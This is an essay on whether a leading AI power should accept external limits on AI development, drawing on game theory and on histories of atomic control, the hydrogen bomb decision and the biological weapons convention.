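# Should a dominant state accept outside limits on its AI development?

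## What it means for a leading state to accept outside limits

The state that leads the world in artificial intelligence (AI) has to decide how fast to develop it and how much say other states should have in that decision. In 2026 the leader is the United States, and the follower, the state closest behind, is China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China trails by six or seven months. Frontier AI, the most capable current systems, promises large economic and military gains, but many researchers fear a loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer stop them.

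The leading state has reason to think AI is dangerous, and it cannot count on its rival to stop. If it races on, it may cause the accident it fears. If it slows down alone, the rival may overtake it. It can try to agree on limits with the rival, but then it has to worry about cheating. The rival may also use threats to try to limit the leader's development. In September 2026, an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, whether the United States should slow down if China would not. He called it "the toughest dilemma", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

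### Five kinds of limit

People use "outside limits" for arrangements that differ widely in who can end them. A limit is external if its terms or enforcement depend partly on other states. The history of arms control includes an example of each kind of external limit, and Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) covers much of that history.

| Kind of limit | Example | External? | Who can lift it |
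|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty limit | Caps on large warships in the Washington and London Naval Treaties between the world wars | Yes | The parties together, or one party by leaving |
| Inspection | Checks at a missile plant under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 | Yes, if other states send or direct the inspectors | The inspected state, by barring the door and risking the deal |
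| Supervision by an international body | UNSCOM, the United Nations commission that oversaw Iraq's disarmament after 1991 | Yes | The body, or the states that direct it |
| A rival's threat | American sanctions and strikes against Iraq | Yes | The rival |
| A limit the leader sets for itself | A national rule that slows the training of new AI models | No | The leader, on any day it likes |

Limits and inspections don't always go together. The naval treaties set limits without inspectors, because nobody could hide a battleship. An AI company can also let in outside evaluators without giving any foreign state a say. Amodei's plan includes both inspections and limits. Mint's *'World has to work together...'* reports that he wants evaluators inside AI companies, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments. Only the last step would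 make American progress depend on a rival's consent.

A self-imposed limit needs nobody's agreement, which is its great attraction. For the same reason nobody else can hold the leader to it.

### The security dilemma

Strength may not free a leading state from this problem, because it alarms other states. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) gave the standard account, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe, whatever it intends. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any colony, so Germany had cause to fear it. When Germany built a strong fleet, the British foreign secretary saw it as the means to conquer Britain.

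Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends largely on what a state would lose if it held back and others did not. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could ignore minor quarrels on the Continent and act once an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and could not safely wait. An AI leader's margin of safety is its lead. Whether it can wait as Britain did depends largely on whether that lead is longer than the time it would need to notice a rival speeding up development and respond.

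Jervis adds that a state that is safe because it is much stronger than everyone else can use that safety as a base for exploiting them, and the others arm in response. They may also distrust its restraint. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state-affiliated Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who see both American calls to slow AI and American refusals to slow it as ways of containing China.

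### One game with three sets of payoffs

Game theorists represent the choice as a grid in which each of two states either races or holds back, and each outcome has a value for each state. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses such a grid to set out the view it opposes, that a powerful state should race to artificial general intelligence (AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive field). If both states hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend the order of these numbers to matter, not their exact size.

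Now suppose that racing carries a danger that falls on both states alike, and that each state that races takes *d* points from both. One racer costs each state *d*, and two racers cost each state 2*d*. Nothing else changes. These are the leader's payoffs for three values of *d* (the follower's are the mirror image):

| Outcome | *d* = 0: prisoner's dilemma | *d* = 1.5: trust game | *d* = 3: restraint is best |
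|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Leader races, follower holds back | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Leader holds back, follower races | 0 | −1.5 | −3 |
| Both race | 2 | −1 | −4 |

When *d* = 0 and the follower holds back, the leader gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the follower races, the leader gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back, so racing is better either way. The follower reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

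At *d* = 1.5, racing against a follower that holds back brings only 2.5, less than the 3 from joint restraint. If the other state races, racing brings −1 and holding back brings −1.5. Each state therefore does best by matching the other. This is a trust game, also called a stag hunt after Rousseau's hunters, who all eat well if they stay at their posts and catch the stag. If one of them runs off after a rabbit, the rest go hungry. The game has two stable outcomes, joint restraint and a race, and which one occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) classifies the race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in nearly all fields, as a trust game.

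At *d* = 3 the leader should hold back whatever the follower does, even without a treaty. Holding back gets it 3 rather than 1 if the follower also holds back, and −3 rather than −4 if the follower races. But −3 is still lower than any outcome in the prisoner's dilemma.

In this game, *d* measures the danger that a state's own racing adds, and the game changes at *d* = 1 and again at *d* = 2. Suppose instead that one racer creates all the danger and a second adds none. A leader that is sure the follower will race then faces the same danger whether or not it races, so it does better by racing, however terrible the danger is. Two people who agree that the technology might be catastrophic can therefore still disagree about restraint, because they disagree about whether having one fewer racer makes catastrophe less likely.

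Real leaders and followers do not have symmetric payoffs, and Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find conditions under which the leader pauses while the follower races. Jervis (1988), in *Realism, Game Theory, and Cooperation*, objects that game-theoretic work takes states' preferences as given and does not examine how often prisoner's dilemmas really occur. His earlier article shows how an analyst can build in the answer by leaving out an option. A British army memorandum of 1903 recommended building a railway towards the Persian–Afghan border after considering what would follow if Britain alone built one, if Russia alone did, and if both did, but not if neither did.

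### Promises from a state that is about to become stronger

Even states that both prefer joint restraint have to believe it will last. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon asked why rational states fight when a settlement would spare both the losses of war. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a state may be unable to bind itself to terms it will later have the power to overturn.

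As a hypothetical example, suppose two states dispute something worth 100. If they fought today, the leader would have a 60 per cent chance of winning and the follower 40 per cent, and each would lose 10 by fighting. Conflict is then worth 50 to the leader and 30 to the follower, so both would do better with a lasting 60–40 split. But suppose the leader expects a breakthrough that will cut the follower's chances to 5 per cent. After that, fighting would bring the follower less than nothing, and the leader would have no reason to keep giving it 40. Even if the leader sincerely promises today to keep the split, the follower would be unwise to rely on that promise and may prefer to fight now for its 30.

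*War as a Commitment Problem* traces preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and fights over sources of future bargaining power to the same cause, a large and rapid shift in power. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies this argument to a state close to developing superintelligence and concludes that the risk of a pre-emptive war is significant.

The problem also runs the other way. If the leader pauses and the follower catches up, the follower's earlier promises bind it no better. Governments change too, and Jervis points out that leaders cannot commit their successors. (Political turnover may not be all bad for agreements: according to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty about a rival's domestic politics can make arms control possible.)

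The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro add a condition about what rivals can see, which Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains. If rivals could fully observe a military build-up that takes time to produce results, they could deter it in advance, and the shift in power would never happen.

### Why states do not simply let each other look

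World military spending came to about $2.7 trillion in 2016, and rivals could often reach the same military balance more cheaply by agreement. Fear of secret cheating is the usual explanation for why they don't, but Coe and Vaynman find it incomplete because a state that wants to be trusted can let inspectors in.

In their model one state could arm and another watches it. With no inspectors, the state that could arm will keep to a deal only if

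$$\delta\,[\lambda+\tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \delta\lambda G-k$$

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds within one period, and *τ* is the chance that the watcher detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the surplus that the deal creates by sparing both sides the cost of arming or conflict. *G* is the gain from having the new weapons, compared with the punishment for getting caught, *k* is the cost of the attempt, and *δ* discounts the future. The left side is what a cheat stands to lose and the right side is what it stands to gain. A quick and decisive weapon raises the gain, so the watcher needs a higher *τ*.

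A deal on limits needs a minimum level of monitoring, but there is also a maximum level of inspection that a state will accept. Inspectors who check a base for forbidden weapons also learn how to attack it. Past some point, the inspecting state would gain more by using that knowledge than by keeping the deal, so the other state refuses to open up that far. Inspection can support a deal only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. Where spies and satellites provide the minimum on their own, the parties don't need inspectors. If inspection revealed nothing of military value, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

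Coe and Vaynman test this on three sets of cases.

- **Iraq, 1990–2003.** Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it went on obstructing inspectors. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while Washington was trying to bring down Saddam Hussein. The disputed sites included his palaces and the office that both concealed weapons work and ran his personal security. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.
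- **The interwar powers.** Battleships took years to build, usually in plain view, and the powers limited them without inspection. Armies and air forces could expand quickly out of civilian life, so limits on them needed inspectors. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have discovered how low its stocks of war material had run.
- **The Cold War.** Talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964. The similar SALT I talks succeeded later, once satellites had improved. In the INF talks the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided that these would expose too much of its own work. The later design gave inspectors one production plant, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones.

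These arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races, not how much of the spending the trade-off caused. The INF talks are perhaps the most persuasive case, since the inspection plan changed while the missiles stayed the same, but the Soviet leadership also changed.

A harder objection is that the model assumes a state will respond when it catches another cheating. NIPP (2026), an American defence-policy institute sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government is reluctant to act on violations and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If so, better inspection would not be enough.

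The trade-off is worst where the restricted thing looks like ordinary civilian equipment or sits beside other secrets. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines the civilian side of this problem, where states also do not want to restrict valuable civilian uses. AI seems to be a mixed case. A very large data centre is hard to hide, but the same chips can serve businesses and armies, and an inspector who sees what is being trained on them may learn how to copy it. A neutral body that reported only whether a state was complying would avoid the trade-off in principle, provided that neither side could penetrate it, as the United States reportedly penetrated UNSCOM.

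### Two meanings of "do not let rivals shape your strategy"

This advice can mean that a leading state should refuse limits that its rivals want. President Trump took that position at the United Nations on 22 September 2026, when he rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to rein in AI and promised that the United States would pursue superintelligence (Revell, 2026, *Trump rebrands AI, rejects 'globalist scheme' to control tech*).

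Accepting outside limits can also mean that a leader should not race just because its rivals do. On this view, a government that lowers its safety standards out of fear of China has let China set them. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, an essay carried by Homeland Security News Wire and Lawfare, quotes the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfectly aligned AI, which does not quite do what people intend. The essay argues that rivals quickly copy AI advances, so racing ahead often speeds those rivals up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the fear of falling behind could lead officials to accept a double-digit chance of losing control.

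In the prisoner's dilemma, a leader without an agreement has no reason to hold back. But each state would get 3 instead of 2 under a limit that neither could escape, which supports an enforceable external limit. In the trust game, the leader's best choice depends on what the follower will do, so a leader that ignores the follower on principle may miss the best available outcome. Only at *d* = 3 can the leader decide whether to hold back without considering what the follower will do.

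A leader that refuses rivals' limits must therefore justify this with a further claim about the facts. It might expect to win outright, and so prefer an open race to joint restraint. It might judge that the follower would cheat undetected, so joint restraint was never really possible. Or it might suspect that the follower wants the limit only to catch up. That suspicion is often reasonable, but it does little to justify refusal, because a limit can help the follower catch up and still leave the leader safer than a race would. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists advantage, disarmament and stability among states' aims in such agreements, and finds that governments have usually pursued several at once.

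## The American nuclear monopoly, 1946–1950: an offer of control and a refusal of restraint

From August 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. During that time it offered to hand the technology over to an international body. In January 1950, five months after the first Soviet test, it refused to forgo a far more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb. Harry Truman was president for both decisions and had several of the same advisers.

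Few of these advisers expected the monopoly to last. During the war, the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant estimated the American and British lead at three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, written in September 1945, allowed for anything from four to twenty years. Stimson thought it mattered less when Russia got the bomb than whether it would be a willing partner by then. He wanted to approach Moscow directly, even if that meant a Soviet bomb came a little sooner.

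### Why inspectors would not be enough

In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired the committee that prepared the American position, and David Lilienthal led its board of consultants. The board's plan, usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, appeared in March as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer et al., 1946).

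The consultants unanimously gave up on the obvious idea they had started with, a ban on atomic weapons policed by inspectors. Peaceful atomic energy and bomb-making share many steps, so inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine onwards. A single uranium separation plant might need 300 of them, checking people as well as meters. Experts good enough to catch a clever cheat would not want such a dreary job, and no inspector could look for a factory that worked on a principle unknown to him. Each state would also still suspect its rivals, which would give it a reason to start a secret programme of its own.

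The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or run everything dangerous, including uranium supplies, production plants and eventually research on explosives. States would keep the safer work, such as small research reactors. An inspector who found a national plant making bomb material would not have to work out its purpose, because the plant itself would break the rules. The scheme relied on controlling uranium, because no chain reaction was possible without it and every later step therefore depended on it.

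The authority would spread its plants among many countries, and a government that wanted bombs would have to openly seize a plant. The board thought that such a government would then need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat, according to *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress (Wu, 1972). That year is a response window, the time other states have to detect and answer a breakout (an advance beyond what the agreement allows) before it becomes decisive.

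The United States would give up its monopoly in stages, with the authority taking over raw materials first, then industrial production, and finally explosives. The United States would disclose its secrets in the same order. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a well-equipped rival as much as one of the five years it would otherwise need. The United States could keep making bombs until its own government decided to stop, and it would still have the plants on its soil throughout the transition. Barnard and colleagues observed that if the plan collapsed, the country would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons".

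The consultants had not wanted to write about stages, but Acheson's committee insisted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wanted Americans to see where they would stand if someone double-crossed them. The consultants feared that a chapter on stages would show other countries that Washington already distrusted them, and they were probably right. But the Senate seems unlikely to have accepted a plan without one.

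### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom the Senate trusted, to present the plan. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), his speech of 14 June 1946, kept the international authority and added punishment for violators. The United Nations Charter allowed each of the five permanent members of the Security Council to veto any penalty, but Baruch wanted no veto when a state broke its atomic promises. He argued that a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret, leaving no time for long debates.

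Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups both opposed Baruch's proposal to write penalties into the treaty, because they expected a serious violation to lead to war whatever the treaty said. Lilienthal granted that their own plan could only warn of a violation, but he doubted that anyone could have absolute security. Baruch thought a warning was worth little unless the violator knew what penalty would follow.

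Baruch's change may have gained little. His own delegation pointed out that the Charter already recognised a right of self-defence, which no veto could remove. The demand was also awkward coming from the United States, which had supported the veto in 1945 because the administration would not let other countries order American forces into action. It also gave Moscow a respectable ground for refusal. Bernhard Bechhoefer, whose history of the talks Wu draws on, thought that it let the Soviet Union oppose the plan "for the wrong reason", on a principle of great-power politics rather than the substance of control.

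Baruch also stated the order of steps more bluntly. Once an adequate system of control was working and the parties had agreed on punishments, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give the authority its full knowledge of production. He did not say how anyone would tell when control was adequate, and his delegation's later memoranda did not settle the question. In July Truman wrote to him that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that the rest of the world could not arm against it.

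### Who gives up what first

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed the opposite order on 19 June. All states would sign a ban on making and using atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each government would punish violators under its own laws. Meanwhile, a committee would study how to ensure that states complied.

| | American sequence | Soviet sequence |
|---|---|---|
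| Early steps | The authority takes control of uranium everywhere, including in the Soviet Union | The United States destroys its bombs |
| Late steps | The United States gives up its bombs and the plants that make them | The parties agree on a system of control |
| If the deal collapses halfway | The Soviet Union has opened its territory and held up its programme; the United States still has bombs | The United States has no bombs and cannot tell whether the Soviet Union is building them |

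The Americans had sent most of their soldiers home, while the Soviet Union had kept large armies. Bush warned that if the United States gave up the bomb in a single step, the Soviet Union would be stronger. Even the Soviet negotiators recognised that once a first treaty had banned the weapon, nobody could guarantee a second treaty on control. Baruch asked in October why America alone should disarm as a gesture of goodwill.

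The American sequence looked no safer to Moscow. Foreign managers would have real authority inside the Soviet Union and might learn its strengths and weaknesses. (Coe and Vaynman describe this inspection trade-off.) The Soviet Union would have to stop its own bomb programme while the Americans kept theirs, and Washington would have a large say in when the last stage arrived. Even after that stage, American engineers would know how to build a bomb. So the commitment problem ran in both directions, and each government had reason to refuse even if the other was sincere.

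Stalin softened his position slightly, according to cables from his personal papers described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose the whole idea of verification. On 7 November Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, proposed permanent international control with special inspection bodies, under the Security Council, and Stalin agreed two days later. But Soviet negotiators then offered only periodic visits to declared plants and proposed almost nothing about the hidden plants that the Americans feared.

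At the end of December 1946 the commission voted ten to none to approve a report based largely on the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. According to OSTI, an office of the US Energy Department, the Soviet Union said it abstained because the proposal did not prohibit the bomb. Truman told Baruch that the result was a tribute to the fairness of the plan. A Soviet diplomat could have read it as a sign of how an authority without a veto would vote. The Soviet Union kept its veto in the Security Council, so the majority could not impose the plan, and the talks dragged on until November 1949.

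### Why a follower close to the bomb could wait

Baruch's offer was large, and no follower could have matched it, because only the United States had bombs to give up. But the United States would give them up only at the end, and only if it was still willing. A follower could compare that prospect with building its own bomb.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the follower looks ten years ahead. A year under the leader's monopoly is worth nothing to it, a year in which both have bombs is worth *w*, and a year in which neither does is worth *v*. The plan takes five years to reach its last step, and the follower puts the chance that the leader will take that step at *p*. Its own bomb would take *T* years. Then it should accept the plan only if

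$$5pv > (10-T)\,w$$

Say that *p* is one half. A follower nine years from a bomb should accept as long as *v* is more than 0.4 times *w*, so it need not even prefer a world without bombs. A follower three years away should accept only if *v* is more than 2.8 times *w*. If it trusted the leader completely, the figure would fall to 1.4. The leader can therefore improve its chances by moving the last step forward or by making its promise easier to believe, but each year of Soviet progress in the meantime works against it. (The sum leaves out the danger of war during an arms race, which would raise the value of a deal, and the possibility of signing and then cheating.)

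The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, a little over three years after Baruch's speech. Barnard and colleagues had expected the American position to change profoundly in "five to twenty years". Stalin could not have known the date in 1946 either, but unlike most of the people bargaining with him, he knew that the crash programme he had ordered in August 1945 was under way.

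It is unclear whether a better offer could have worked. *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (Chace, 1996) treats Acheson's effort as a lost chance that might have prevented the Cold War. One American mistake was to test atomic bombs at Bikini in July 1946, less than a month after the talks opened. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed that the control body decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases", and Wu thinks the Americans missed an opening by not asking which cases those were.

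The Soviet evidence counts against Chace's reading, though it is limited. The Wilson Center account concludes that Stalin's close attention to the talks does not show that he thought an agreement possible or even desirable. He also wanted to deny Washington any political advantage from its monopoly, and a reasonable-sounding counter-proposal would help to do that. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, but added that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons. Stalin may have wanted the bomb whatever the Americans did, or because he was sure they would keep theirs. A more believable offer could have changed something only in the second case, and we cannot tell from Gromyko's remark which it was.

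### A weapon that neither side had yet

The Soviet test revived an American proposal for the "super", or hydrogen bomb. An atomic bomb splits heavy nuclei. The super would use an atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and a designer could make the explosion larger by adding more of this cheap fuel.

Lilienthal now chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for building such a weapon. He consulted its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. On 30 October they reported that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, and that they expected it to be some hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs. None of the eight members present endorsed an all-out programme, but they were not asking for general restraint. The same report urged the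 government to look at ways of making more material for ordinary atomic bombs and to speed up work on battlefield versions.

Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, signed the majority annex, which called on the United States to renounce the super unconditionally. They argued that a weapon with no upper limit on its power might become a weapon of genocide, and that by forgoing it the country could set an example that put some limit on war. They did not claim that the Soviet Union would follow the example. If it built a super and used it, they argued, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs as with a super.

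The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, condemned the weapon in stronger moral terms, calling it "an evil thing considered in any light", but their advice was more cautious. They proposed that the United States invite other nations to join it in a solemn pledge not to develop the weapon. According to the committee's summary, they wanted the American commitment to depend on the Soviet response. Fermi explained in 1954 that he had wanted to "outlaw the thing before it was born" (Polenberg 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

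Their pledge avoided most of the problems of 1946. Neither side had a hydrogen bomb, so neither had to give one up first. The pledge also did not need foreign inspectors. The committee believed that nobody could be sure a design worked without exploding it, and Fermi and Rabi thought it highly probable that American instruments would detect another power's test. One state could therefore check the other from outside, as it later could with the satellites that made SALT I possible.

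The pledge had a weakness, because a test comes at the end of the work and a cheat could do nearly everything else unseen. Lilienthal's commission put the minimum development time at three years, and the United States might have needed most of that to catch up if it had honoured the pledge strictly. Fermi and Rabi relied on the stockpile of atomic bombs to keep the country safe during that time. Whether the pledge was prudent depended more on whether the stockpile could do so than on Soviet honesty.

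### The case for going ahead

The commission itself was divided. Its 9 November memorandum to Truman, Lilienthal's *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949), was later printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States*. Lilienthal and two other commissioners, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth, advised against building the weapon at that time. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to use the prospect of it to secretly reopen talks with Moscow on control, then build it if the talks failed and the Defense Department agreed.

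The commissioners who disagreed about policy shared a list of technical premises. The Russians could probably build a super about as fast as the Americans. American detectors would probably pick up the first Soviet test. Building supers might not let the United States destroy much more area by 1956 than making more ordinary atomic bombs would. Delivery by ship might even leave the United States, with its exposed coasts, more vulnerable than Russia. Dean concluded from the first premise that renouncing the weapon would grant the Soviet Union a potential monopoly and might shake the confidence of allies in Western Europe, although the premises seem to favour restraint.

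Smyth replied that a decision to hold back would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. He wanted new negotiations, conducted without a threat, and an early review if they failed. Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, argued that a reversal might be dangerous, because in a delicate situation Moscow could take it as a declaration of hostile intent. He also doubted that the Kremlin would believe a renunciation, and feared that a Soviet programme might already be well advanced.

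The Joint Chiefs of Staff were blunter in *The United States Military Position* (1949). They called it "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon and the United States not to, and said that American abstention would not prevent others from developing it.

On that last point the chiefs were close to the General Advisory Committee's majority, who thought an American programme would not deter the Russians from starting one. Both groups treated the Soviet decision as largely independent of the American one. They disagreed about how bad it would be to face Soviet hydrogen bombs with only atomic bombs. The majority thought the existing stockpile would be enough, and Lilienthal agreed. The chiefs thought a bigger weapon might deter war and would use scarce ore more efficiently.

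Truman sided with the chiefs on 31 January 1950. In his public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman, 1950), he announced that the work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. Truman's directive to Lilienthal (1950) was narrower. In it, he told the commission to determine whether the weapon was technically feasible, and left the scale and pace of the effort to the commission and the Defense Department.

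The National Security Council's *NSC 68* quotes the paper that recommended the directive, in which officials raised the question of whether a feasibility programme would prejudge the more fundamental decisions to come. It largely did because, as the advisers had already explained, only a test could settle whether the weapon worked, and a test required building one.

### Would Stalin have held back too?

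The United States exploded its first thermonuclear device on 1 November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a bomb with thermonuclear fuel on 12 August 1953, and on 22 November 1955 it tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb, a design with no practical upper limit on its explosive yield.

Soviet physicists began thermonuclear work in 1948, before the American debate. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway judged that Stalin was unlikely to have answered American restraint with his own. Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet weapon, wrote in his memoirs that the Soviet leadership would have taken an American halt for either a trick or a sign of weakness. Both views are informed opinion about something that never happened, but Sakharov later became a famous advocate of disarmament and had little reason to excuse either government.

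The best argument for restraint does not depend on Stalin's cooperation. Herbert York, an American weapons physicist, concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that the Oppenheimer committee had been basically correct. The dates partly support him. The United States took two years and nine months from Truman's decision to its first test. Had it waited for the Soviet test of August 1953 and then moved at the same speed, it would have had its own device by about May 1956, half a year after the Soviet two-stage bomb. It would not have been helpless in the meantime, because in November 1952 it tested a purely atomic bomb of about 500 kilotons, somewhat more powerful than the Soviet bomb of 1953.

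That gap is tolerable if one believes, as Fermi and Rabi did, that a large atomic arsenal was deterrent enough. But an official in 1950 could not have known the dates, and had just seen the Soviet atomic bomb arrive earlier than many had predicted. *NSC 68* said that a Soviet lead would greatly increase the risk of an attack on the United States or of pressure on its allies. It described the benefit of an American lead more modestly, as a chance to put more pressure on the Soviet Union "for the time being".

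The United States never offered the Soviet government the pledge that Fermi and Rabi had suggested, or the secret talks that Dean and Strauss had wanted to try before building the hydrogen bomb.

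## Biological weapons, 1969–1992: giving up a weapon without waiting for rivals

Twenty years after most of Oppenheimer's committee urged Truman to renounce the hydrogen bomb unconditionally, President Richard Nixon unconditionally renounced biological weapons, which use living germs to cause disease. He announced the decision on 25 November 1969 in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Nixon, 1969). He gave up both lethal and incapacitating biological weapons and limited American work to defence, such as immunisation, without asking the Soviet Union to do the same first. In February 1970 he added toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The stocks awaiting destruction included over 200 pounds of anthrax, according to *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001).

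The renunciation had limits. *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (National Security Council, 1969), the formal order from Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, allowed officials to keep studying offensive uses of biological agents as far as defence required. The same review also led the United States to keep its chemical weapons, about 30,000 tons of agent, to deter chemical attacks and answer them in kind.

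### Why officials thought the weapon was worth little

The United States had little to give up. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's review, *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), put the cost of the biological programme at $36.4 million a year, compared with $172 million for chemical weapons. The armed forces had eight aircraft spray devices, no missiles ready to carry germs and no large stock of dried agents.

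The National Security Council staff concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility" for the United States, although the group wrote that a small amount could infect hundreds of square miles. Commanders could not reliably predict the effects or confine them to a target. In an all-out nuclear war, germs would probably add little to the destruction. They were also poorly suited to retaliation, because the United States would have to recognize an outbreak as an attack, strike back, and then wait for the enemy's population to fall ill. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack.

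Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported a purely defensive programme. The group's report also set out the case for keeping the weapon: it cost very little, protected the country against technological surprise and might help to deter others. Nixon could have reversed his policy in a day, but without a working plant the United States would have needed two to three years to make militarily useful quantities of incapacitating germs.

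A nuclear power gains less from biological weapons than a weaker state with no other means of mass killing. The group thought that a country with even limited modern industry could make crude biological weapons cheaply, largely from published knowledge. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* finds it plausible that American planners feared a "poor man's atomic bomb". On this reading, Nixon misled other countries by suggesting that germs were not worth the effort, although secret American field trials had shown how many people they could kill. The declassified papers partly support this reading, because the group wrote that once the United States had given up biological weapons, it would be in its interest to get others to promise the same.

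Nixon had domestic reasons too. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for the review because he expected criticism of the weapons programmes to grow, and the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam had intensified it. Wampler reports that the day after the announcement, Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved it. Nixon sacrificed little by giving up biological weapons, since most of his advisers thought them nearly useless and the decision won him praise.

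### A treaty without inspectors

In July 1969 Britain had proposed a treaty banning biological weapons alone. Before Nixon's announcement, only Canada supported it. The Soviet Union wanted a single ban on chemical and biological weapons, with each state policing itself, but changed its position in 1971. The United States and the Soviet Union then settled the final text of the Biological Weapons Convention. States signed it on 10 April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. It prohibits developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or transferring the weapons. It has no inspection system, and the two governments dropped the British draft's ban on research.

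Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, writes that they removed on-site verification from that draft as well. The American officials who reviewed the draft in 1969 described it differently, as containing no on-site verification, only a procedure for the United Nations to investigate complaints.

The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group warned that the United States could not detect violations on its own, and that accepting one unverifiable treaty would make others harder to refuse. But it also argued that the United States, having already limited itself to research, would be no less safe with the treaty than without it. A promise from the Soviet Union might restrain it a little, and the United States would give up nothing more in return.

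That argument is sound only because Nixon had already made his decision. He gave up the weapon before the talks, which left American negotiators with little to trade for inspections. The group saw this danger with chemical weapons and warned that giving them up unilaterally would remove a major source of bargaining leverage.

In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), printed in the Public Papers of the Presidents, Nixon assured Americans that restraint would not expose them to surprise by an enemy who ignored it, and promised that the intelligence agencies would keep watch. But the agencies could learn little. In an estimate from the Nixon years, reprinted in Air University's *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, analysts wrote that recent evidence pointed to Soviet development of biological weapons, but that they could not estimate the types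 or quantities. Nixon's assurance therefore depended much more on nuclear deterrence than on detecting violations.

### The programme behind the signature

The Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons since 1928. Leitenberg dates the Central Committee's approval of a massive expansion to the end of 1971, months before the Soviet Union signed the convention. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, places the decision between 1969 and 1971. A secret order in 1971 created Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian biotechnology enterprise but ran much of the new programme for the military. Its scientists were to use genetic engineering to make germs deadlier, hardier and more resistant to antibiotics.

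The whole programme, which also included laboratories under the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, grew to 40 to 50 facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants were kept ready for wartime, and together they could have begun producing thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the programme employed 25,000 to 32,000 people at its peak, plus about 10,000 in the Defence Ministry's own laboratories.

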